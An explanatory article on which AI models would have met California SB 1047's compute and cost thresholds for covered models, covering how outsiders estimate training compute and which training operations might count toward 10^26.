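# Which AI models would have fallen under California's SB 1047

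## The compute and cost tests in SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The duties applied only to developers of a "covered model", as defined in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol, with redactions. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological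 weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to give the state Attorney General annual compliance statements and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours, and to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026.

The bill's reach therefore depended on the definition, which was based on how much computation went into training a model and what that computation would have cost.

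### Training and training compute

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers as they work through examples, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, such as 3.5 × 7.1, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model.

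That total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second and often write as FLOPS. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against this mistake, and SB 1047 made it more likely by using both quantities. The bill defined a covered model by a total of 10^26 operations, and a "computing cluster" (whose operators had separate duties to check their customers) by a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

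Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 per week. At that rate, one A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 A100s would need about one year. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

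Developers first pre-train a model on a huge and varied body of text, images or other data, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which includes further training on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers have since put more compute into training models to reason step by step, so whether the bill covers a model near the threshold may depend on which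 operations count, and the bill's wording does not settle that.

### Why 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required reports on any model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025), and SB 1047 repeats that wording almost exactly. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American number arbitrary, and a derivation of it is hard to find.

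The case for using compute at all is stronger. Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks a model's capabilities, is inexpensive to measure, and can be estimated before training starts. The early estimate mattered for SB 1047 because several of its duties began before training. They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, suitable for identifying models that deserve a closer look but not for determining by itself what developers must do about them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, also questioned whether a threshold should rest on cost and number of computations, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill would have covered, or more so.

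The legislators knew that no existing model met the bill's compute test. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the compute in the test. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, models would reach the threshold in about 20 months, so the models of 2024 and 2025 are an interesting test of the definition.

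### The definition, part by part

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendment between March and August 2024, and descriptions of the bill written at different times do not always match. This section describes the enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. Under that text, a model could have become a covered model in two ways until 2027.

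The main one had two conditions, called here the compute trigger and the cost trigger.

- **Compute trigger.** Training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Integer operations work on whole numbers. Most AI training uses floating-point arithmetic, but a developer could not have escaped the test by switching formats.
- **Cost trigger.** That quantity of computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill priced it at average market rates for rented cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

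The cost test used what the computing would have cost at the average price of rented cloud machines, regardless of what the company actually spent. A company that owned its data centres or had negotiated a steep discount would still have had to use that average price. The figure excluded salaries, data purchases and office space. It was based on prices on the day training began, so a later fall in chip rental rates would not have released a model from coverage. The developer made the assessment, but the word "reasonably" left room for the Attorney General to dispute it in court.

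The bill also used this notional price to cap fines. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute at cloud prices, rising to 30% for any later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

A model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test. The bill does not put "and" between them, but it specifies computing power above 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars", which leaves little doubt that the cost test narrows the group of models that meet the compute test. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory outline of the bill, joins the two tests with a capitalised "AND".

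Many summaries nonetheless get this wrong, either by writing "or" between the two conditions or by dropping one of them. The law firm Pillsbury, for example, wrote that the law would apply to models costing at least $100 million to train, and gave no compute figure in that description. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations on cheap, efficient chips, at a cloud price of $80 million, and another uses 8×10^25 operations on expensive chips, at $150 million. A definition with "or" would cover both models, but the enrolled text covers neither because each meets only one condition.

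Early drafts also covered models that performed similarly to a model over the compute line, but legislators removed this provision before the bill passed.

A model also counted as covered if someone made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million, based on cloud prices at the start of fine-tuning. The bill defined fine-tuning as the use of further data to adjust the weights of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative", so a model below the main threshold could not qualify under this test, however much compute its further training took. That training might still push the model's own total past 10^26 operations if the earlier training counted too.

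The fine-tuning trigger mostly determined who was responsible for a modified model. If the fine-tuning passed the trigger, the modified version was a new covered model and the company that fine-tuned it became its developer; otherwise, responsibility largely stayed with the original developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this could work. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short chunks of text), while OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, an outsider could alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of data used to train it, and the original developer would have had to anticipate the result.

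The $10 million condition was added after that June analysis, and it seems to have introduced a flaw, probably through a drafting mistake. Read literally, the enrolled definition of a "covered model derivative" includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheaper fine-tuning, by far the most common kind, would then produce neither a covered model nor a derivative. This hardly affects which companies' flagship models the bill would have covered.

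### When the numbers applied and who could change them

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would almost certainly have taken effect on 1 January 2025. The enrolled text has no general start date and no urgency clause to make it take effect immediately, so the default rule in the state constitution would have applied. The California State Assembly's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) lists 1 January 2025 as the day statutes take effect, and *California Bills That Take Immediate Effect* (Micheli, 2024) explains that a bill signed in September 2024 would usually take effect on that date.

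The bill had no provision for models already in training on that day. The duties that applied "before beginning to initially train" could hardly have bound a developer who had begun in 2024, but those that applied before commercial or public use could have, if the model was released in 2025. A run that a developer planned to keep below 10^26 operations and then extended past that threshold raises a similar problem, which the bill also doesn't address.

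From 1 January 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen each year with the California Consumer Price Index, rounded to the nearest $100. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the compute figures of 10^26 and 3×10^25, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it missed the 2027 deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

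The agency could not change the dollar amounts. Apart from the yearly inflation adjustment, only the legislature could. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the compute figure might need to move in either direction, since models at 10^25 might turn out to be dangerous, or models at 10^26 might look harmless once others had reached 10^28. It also noted that if the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the agency could not have brought them back under the bill by regulation. Even if the agency had cut the compute figure to 10^25, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $60 million to train.

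The same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, apply to all models released or announced in 2024 and 2025, because no inflation adjustment or agency regulation was due before the end of 2025.

### Two numbers that few developers publish

Applying the definition requires knowing how much compute a model's training used and what that compute would cost at cloud prices, and neither figure is public for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major AI developers, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least transparent about. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

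Even developers who let anyone download their models tend not to disclose how much compute they used for training. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documentation of 41 such releases or groups of releases, from 17 model families, against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. Only two met the criterion for the compute used in final training. The criterion was strict, and some of the other reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget but too little detail on the method or the stage of training covered. When Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within a family, they counted ten cases in which a compute disclosure disappeared and six in which one appeared. Outsiders can make some use of partial figures, but the developers of many closed commercial models don't publish even those.

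SB 1047 would have shown the public which companies considered themselves covered, because those companies would have had to post safety protocols and audit reports. The enrolled text did not require developers to publish their operation counts or cost assessments. After the veto there were no filings under the bill, so each model's status has to be judged from outside estimates of both numbers.

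## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

The best-known outside estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public database covers more than 3,600 AI models. Epoch's researchers record the developer's compute figure when there is one. Otherwise, they can multiply the model's size by the amount of training data, multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, or work backwards from the model's test scores. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to these methods, the researchers prefer to use size and data, because chip-based estimates usually require a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used. They use test scores when they know too little for either calculation.

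AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI counts this step as two operations, to match the way chip makers usually report speed. A source that counts it as one will report half as much compute for the same training run. Epoch AI's database also lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so the main figure for a model can leave out part of its post-training compute.

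### Parameters and data

For a language model, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token to make a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

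Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an easy case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on it, describes a "dense" model with 405 billion parameters, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25

Meta's paper gives the same total, according to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch's table of individual models. That total is 38% of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of this size.

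Many other models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula must count only the parameters active for each token, because the rest aren't used in the arithmetic. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, includes a calculation for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3×10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1×10^25, which is 31 times too high and more than the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

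The formula is a shortcut that can be noticeably off for small models. Epoch AI works through the example of the model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Adding up the arithmetic layer by layer gives 7.0×10^18 operations, while the shortcut gives about 9.6×10^18. The shortcut overestimates mainly because nearly 30% of that model's parameters are in lookup tables, which need no arithmetic. Such tables are a much smaller share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

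Bad inputs are a bigger problem. The entry for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes its figure of 500 billion parameters from an online post and derives its 8.35 trillion tokens from a claim that ByteDance used about a tenth of a 500-terabyte collection. The formula then gives 2.5×10^25 operations, which looks as exact as the figure for Llama. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 operations labels this estimate "high-precision", while *Compute-intensive models* labels the same number "Speculative", which is more accurate. For GLM-4, another Chinese model, the developers said they used ten trillion tokens, but the 200 billion parameters in the calculation are an unsourced guess.

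### Chips and time

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Compute-intensive models has an estimate of this kind for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without giving its training compute. Second-hand reports suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips (312 trillion operations per second each at peak). Epoch's central estimate is 2.1×10^25 operations. Running at full speed, that many chips would have needed about 31 days. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation, which stretches the time to between 62 and 104 days. For instance, 94 days (8.1 million seconds) at 33% gives:

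25,000 × 8.1 million × 312 trillion × 0.33 ≈ 2.1×10^25

The 94 days and 33% are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same total. Because OpenAI has confirmed none of the inputs, Epoch's 90% interval is wide, from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25. But even the top of that interval is less than half of 10^26, so a rough estimate is enough to conclude that GPT-4 was below the compute trigger.

Training time is often unknown. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, could more often estimate GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) predicted durations that were not stated from the trend among the largest models, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout.

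The assumption of 40% utilisation is about right for some models. Nvidia reported 41–42% for Nemotron-4 340B, a large model it released in 2024. But utilisation can be much lower. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s, and puts utilisation at 21% in pre-training, 14% in a phase of training on long texts and 8% in a later phase. The total was 5.7×10^22 operations, which the developers had to work out to see which duties they had under the EU's AI Act. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% would have estimated about 1.1×10^23, or twice as much.

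The EngGPT2 paper also explains that post-training tends to have low utilisation because the model has to generate text token by token and the chips often wait for each other. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models involves a lot of text generation, so an outsider who applies a pre-training utilisation rate to all of a reasoning model's GPU-hours will probably overestimate its compute.

The chip's peak speed can be uncertain too, because it depends on the number format, which sets how precisely the chip stores each number. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one chip running for a week, but not the number format or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. An outsider who knows only how long a company occupied a cluster may also count experiments and failed runs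 along with the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

### Test scores

Some developers publish too little for either calculation. In that case, researchers can use benchmark imputation, which infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. Examples of such tests are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. Models with more training compute generally score higher, so a score is some evidence of how much compute the developer used. Epoch AI describes the procedure:

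1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates scores to training compute. Scores are low at first, then climb, then level off near the maximum.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

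Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the training compute of newer ones. To limit this error, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

They then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute they knew, refitting the curves, and estimating the missing figures from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. These are the results they list:

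| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from scores | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
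| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimate is furthest off for DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably because the model was unusually efficient for its time. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B changes from too low to too high when the researchers leave out the smaller models in its family as well, so the estimates depend a good deal on which other models they use to draw the curves.

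None of the models in the table used more than 3.8×10^25 operations, so researchers must extend the curves past the models they are based on to estimate a model near 10^26. A curve may also have begun to flatten there, so that a difference of a point or two in the score means a large difference in compute. Estimates for the models that matter most under SB 1047 may therefore be off by more than the average error of 2.2.

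Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 do a lot of extra computing when they answer a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. An estimate from a curve based on ordinary models would therefore be too high. The researchers also declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way. It came out later than the other models they had estimated from scores, and they expected more efficient training to make the result too high.

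Benchmark scores can also lead outsiders to underestimate a model's size. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had more pre-training data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection of training data and similar techniques.

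There are no standard benchmarks for the leading image and video generators. For video, Epoch AI estimates training compute from people's preferences between the outputs of different models and from what it knows of each company's computing resources. Its reference point is Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 operations to train. If people prefer the videos from OpenAI's Sora, that suggests Sora used more than 10^25 operations, but it gives little idea of whether it used 2×10^25 or 2×10^26.

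Researchers often combine these methods with remarks from developers, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. The company Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4×10^24 operations. But Inflection had reported 1.0×10^25 for its previous, weaker model, so the researchers assumed that the new one had used at least as much. The true figure for GPT-4 may be higher than Epoch's estimate, or Inflection may have calculated the 40% from a different estimate.

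### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Applied to SB 1047's compute trigger, they imply these cut-offs:

| Label | Whole interval below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Whole interval above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
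|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |
| Likely | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 3.2×10^24 | 3.1×10^27 |

An entry counts as Confident if the developer reported the figures directly, or if the only missing input is utilisation, since the usual range of 30–50% is fairly narrow. Further gaps, such as an unknown number format, can lower it to Likely. An entry is Speculative if the researchers had to use plausible ranges for basic facts like the training time, as they did for GPT-4.

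The labels are too coarse to settle close cases. Taken literally, the Speculative label on GPT-4 would allow a figure as high as 6.5×10^26, but the interval that Epoch's researchers calculated for that model ends at 4.4×10^25. The Confident label on Llama 3.1 405B would allow 1.1×10^26, just over the bill's threshold, even though Meta published the total. These ranges are so wide partly because each label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. An interval calculated for a specific model is better evidence when one is available.

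### How much error a verdict can survive

Whether an error matters depends on how far the estimate is from 10^26, as the table below shows for three estimates. The lowest is close to the 6.4×10^25 that Epoch AI inferred from test scores for GPT-4.5, a model for which different methods give conflicting estimates. The other two are Epoch AI's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3.

| Estimate | If 5 times too high | If 2 times too high | If 2 times too low | If 5 times too low |
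|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 3×10^25 | **1.2×10^26** | **3×10^26** |
| 1.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 7.5×10^25 | **3×10^26** | **7.5×10^26** |
| 4.6×10^26 | 9.2×10^25 | **2.3×10^26** | **9.2×10^26** | **2.3×10^27** |

Bold figures are above the compute trigger. A model estimated at 6×10^25 would be misclassified if the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.7, and one estimated at 1.5×10^26 would be misclassified if the estimate were too high by a factor of 1.5. Both errors are smaller than the average error of benchmark imputation. A model estimated at 4.6×10^26 would be classified correctly unless the estimate were at least 4.6 times too high.

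If an estimate comes from test scores alone, and the errors are about as large as in Epoch's test, equally likely in both directions, and distributed as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then there is about a 30% chance that a model estimated at 6×10^25 was really above 10^26. The chance that a model was really below 10^26 is about a third if the estimate is 1.5×10^26, and about 5% if it is 4.6×10^26. The method probably overestimates newer and more efficient models more often than it underestimates them, which would lower the first of these chances and raise the other two.

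These odds don't apply to Grok-3, because its estimate is based on the hardware used and on statements from xAI. *Compute-intensive models* marks the estimate of 4.6×10^26 operations Confident, and even a third of that, 1.5×10^26, would exceed the bill's threshold of 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much less certain: Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the model probably used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, a range with the threshold in the middle.

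### Developers now disclose less

A few years ago, outsiders had much less need to estimate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the parameters, training tokens and operations for the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and several from Google and DeepMind. For the largest version of GPT-3, it gives 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14×10^23 operations. The formula predicts almost exactly the same number of operations.

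By April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) had listed 81 models with training compute estimated above 10^23 operations. Another 86, including Claude 3 and Sora, might have passed that level but lacked confirmed training details. Rahman, Owen and You asked developers to report their compute.

Several companies revealed their training operations and hardware for the first time in reports to the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only two of the 13 companies it assessed, IBM and the business AI company Writer, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the nine criteria on compute, and these four include the developers of the models thought to have used the most.

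The drop in the index's average score overstates the change because its researchers replaced more than half of their criteria in 2025, made some of the others stricter, and assessed several companies for the first time. Individual companies' disclosures are better evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6.0×10^23 operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, although it was one of the three most transparent companies overall. Meta published the size, data and compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but released no technical report for its successor, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Islam and Zaman's comparison of successive open releases also suggests that companies are disclosing less.

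The decline affects some models more than others. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta let anyone download their flagship models, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that all four still disclosed the size of their training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model, so outsiders can often apply the formula even if the developer never states the compute. DeepSeek also disclosed its training hardware and duration, which outsiders can use to make a second estimate.

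OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less. Stanford HAI reports that they released some of their most resource-intensive models without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times, so neither formula can be applied directly. It also says that American developers have not directly reported the training compute of their recent models. This is true of the largest models of 2025, but IBM and Writer are exceptions.

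Researchers often lacked such details. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 operations, seven have compute figures based only on test scores. Another eight have no figure, all from OpenAI or Google: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

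## Which computation counts toward 10^26

The compute trigger in SB 1047 applies to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, but the bill neither defines training nor lists the operations to include. Even a developer with complete training records would therefore have had to interpret it. Besides pre-training a model, a developer may put it through reinforcement learning, generate text for it to learn from, train a larger model for it to imitate, and run many experiments. The bill allows the developer a "reasonable" assessment, but grammatically that phrase seems to apply only to the cost, not to the number of operations.

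### Post-training by the original developer

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, then uses another 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning and other post-training before release. If only pre-training counts, the model is 20% below the 10^26 threshold. If post-training also counts, the total is 1.2×10^26, and the bill covers the model as long as that computing would cost more than $100 million.

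The fine-tuning trigger applies only to further training of a model that is already covered. This base model isn't covered, so the trigger doesn't apply, even though the 4×10^25 operations used in post-training exceed the 3×10^25 it requires. The post-training therefore counts toward a threshold only if it is included in the main total.

The case for counting only pre-training rests on the bill's structure. Fine-tuning has its own threshold, dollar figure and pricing date, which suggests that the legislators saw it as separate. Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pre-training in compute thresholds generally. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that counting it would require developers to measure again for every fine-tuned version. They accept that post-training can improve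 a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they would address that mainly by testing what the model can do.

The bill's wording fits better with counting both pre-training and post-training. It defines a model weight as a number that is "adjusted through training", and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. The separate threshold for fine-tuning is no reason to exclude the post-training of a base model below 10^26, because the bill doesn't define that as fine-tuning. The phrase "initial training" can't simply mean pre-training, because the bill's definition of a developer treats fine-tuning a covered model as one way of performing initial training. The bill also took its wording from President Biden's executive order. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy writers, describes adding pre-training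 and post-training compute as the standard method and the one that order used.

Whether to count post-training made little difference while it was small. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning models arrived around September 2024. At that ratio, if both counted, a model would be covered once its pre-training reached 9.9×10^25 operations. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which would lower the figure to 8.3×10^25. If post-training took half as much as pre-training, as in the example above, the figure would be 6.7×10^25. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew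 four- to fivefold a year, so the gap between the two counts was widening quickly in 2025.

Different companies may also carry out the two stages. If one company released a base model trained with 8×10^25 operations and another added 4×10^25 in post-training, the finished model would still total 1.2×10^26. But the bill defines a developer as a person who trains a model with enough compute, or who fine-tunes a covered model past the fine-tuning trigger, and neither company would meet that definition. On a literal reading, the finished model would be a covered model without a developer, and nobody would have had the bill's duties for it.

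### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on one. So generating a token with a model three times as large as the one being trained takes about as much computation as training on that token once. If the developer then keeps only one sample in ten, generating the data with such a model takes about ten times as much computation as training on it once.

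Few models come close to that. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, partly with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, used compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case.

The most natural reading of SB 1047 seems to be that it counts pre-training and post-training but not the computation used to generate synthetic data. Generating this data doesn't adjust the new model's weights, and a developer who bought the same amount of text from a publisher would count no computation for it. "Trained using" could be stretched to include generating the data, since the developer does so to train the model. Epoch AI notes that Biden's order left synthetic data out, and Epoch's own estimates also exclude it while adding up pre-training and post-training.

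Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training a model from running it, because the model generates answers during training and then learns from them. Generating those answers is part of the training procedure, and nothing in the bill suggests that a developer should exclude the computation it takes.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", which raises the related question of whether the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how well such students perform, gives a formula for total compute with separate settings for producing the teacher's outputs and for training the teacher. Researchers can set the second to zero if the teacher already exists.

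Whether a teacher model's training compute counts could decide whether its student falls under SB 1047. If the teacher took 2×10^26 operations to train and the student 5×10^24, the student alone is at 5% of the threshold, but the two together are at more than twice it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project uses, except what went into existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. That appears to include a teacher trained to produce the student. Counting this broadly would also make it harder for a developer to avoid the bill by moving computation out of the final run.

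However, the bill counts the computing used to train "an artificial intelligence model", and the teacher and student are different models. The student also isn't a copy of the teacher, so it wouldn't count as a derivative. A developer could therefore have kept a covered teacher private and released an uncovered student. The bill's duties before training would still have applied to the teacher. The developer would apparently also have had to assess the teacher for critical harms before using it to train another model, since the bill exempts only uses related to training or evaluating the covered model itself, or to legal compliance.

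### Abandoned runs and experiments

Counting experiments would have changed the bill's reach the most. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. OpenAI's total is an estimate, while the totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from their filings to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

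| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to convert estimated operation counts into dollars using assumed utilisation rates and chip rental prices. MiniMax's share drops sharply, to about 12%, if a single family of video models is excluded.

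If operations were proportional to spending, and each model were assigned its share of the company's research, a final run of about 10^25 operations would have been enough to pass the threshold at OpenAI's ratio, and about 2.3×10^25 at MiniMax's. Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8×10^25 operations in its final run, would have been above 10^26 at any of the three ratios. These figures probably overstate how much research adds to the total, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs and so yield fewer operations per dollar. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would put the final run needed to pass the threshold between 2.5×10^25 and 8.3×10^25 operations.

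A broader count would mostly have added more models from the largest companies. Denain and Wu assume ranges for pre-training with midpoints of 25% utilisation and $2.25 per GPU-hour. At those values, MiniMax's entire R&D compute for the year comes to about 5.6×10^25 operations and Z.ai's to about 8.5×10^25. On these assumptions, neither company would have reached 10^26 even if it had used all of that compute for one model.

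The bill's wording gives little support for counting experiments. An abandoned run trains a model that the developer throws away, and the released model benefits only from what the researchers learned. The bill has no rule for dividing the compute of one experiment among several later models. It also uses the price of computing "at the start of training", which would be hard to date if earlier experiments counted as part of the training.

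If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy should still count because they helped shape the final weights. The operations between the copy and the crash did not affect those weights. If a developer averages the weights of two separately trained models to make a third, the training of both contributed to the result.

### Several products from one base model

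A developer can post-train one base model in several ways and release each version as a product. Suppose the base model took 9×10^25 operations and each of three versions took another 5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^26, but each version received only 9.5×10^25 operations of training. Adding up the versions would be hard to defend under a test for a single model, because no one set of weights received all that training. If each version instead took 2×10^25 operations of post-training, each would total 1.1×10^26 and exceed the threshold, although their shared base would be below it.

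The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* applies the fine-tuning threshold to the "additional" operations alone, so a modified version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if its own further training used enough computation.

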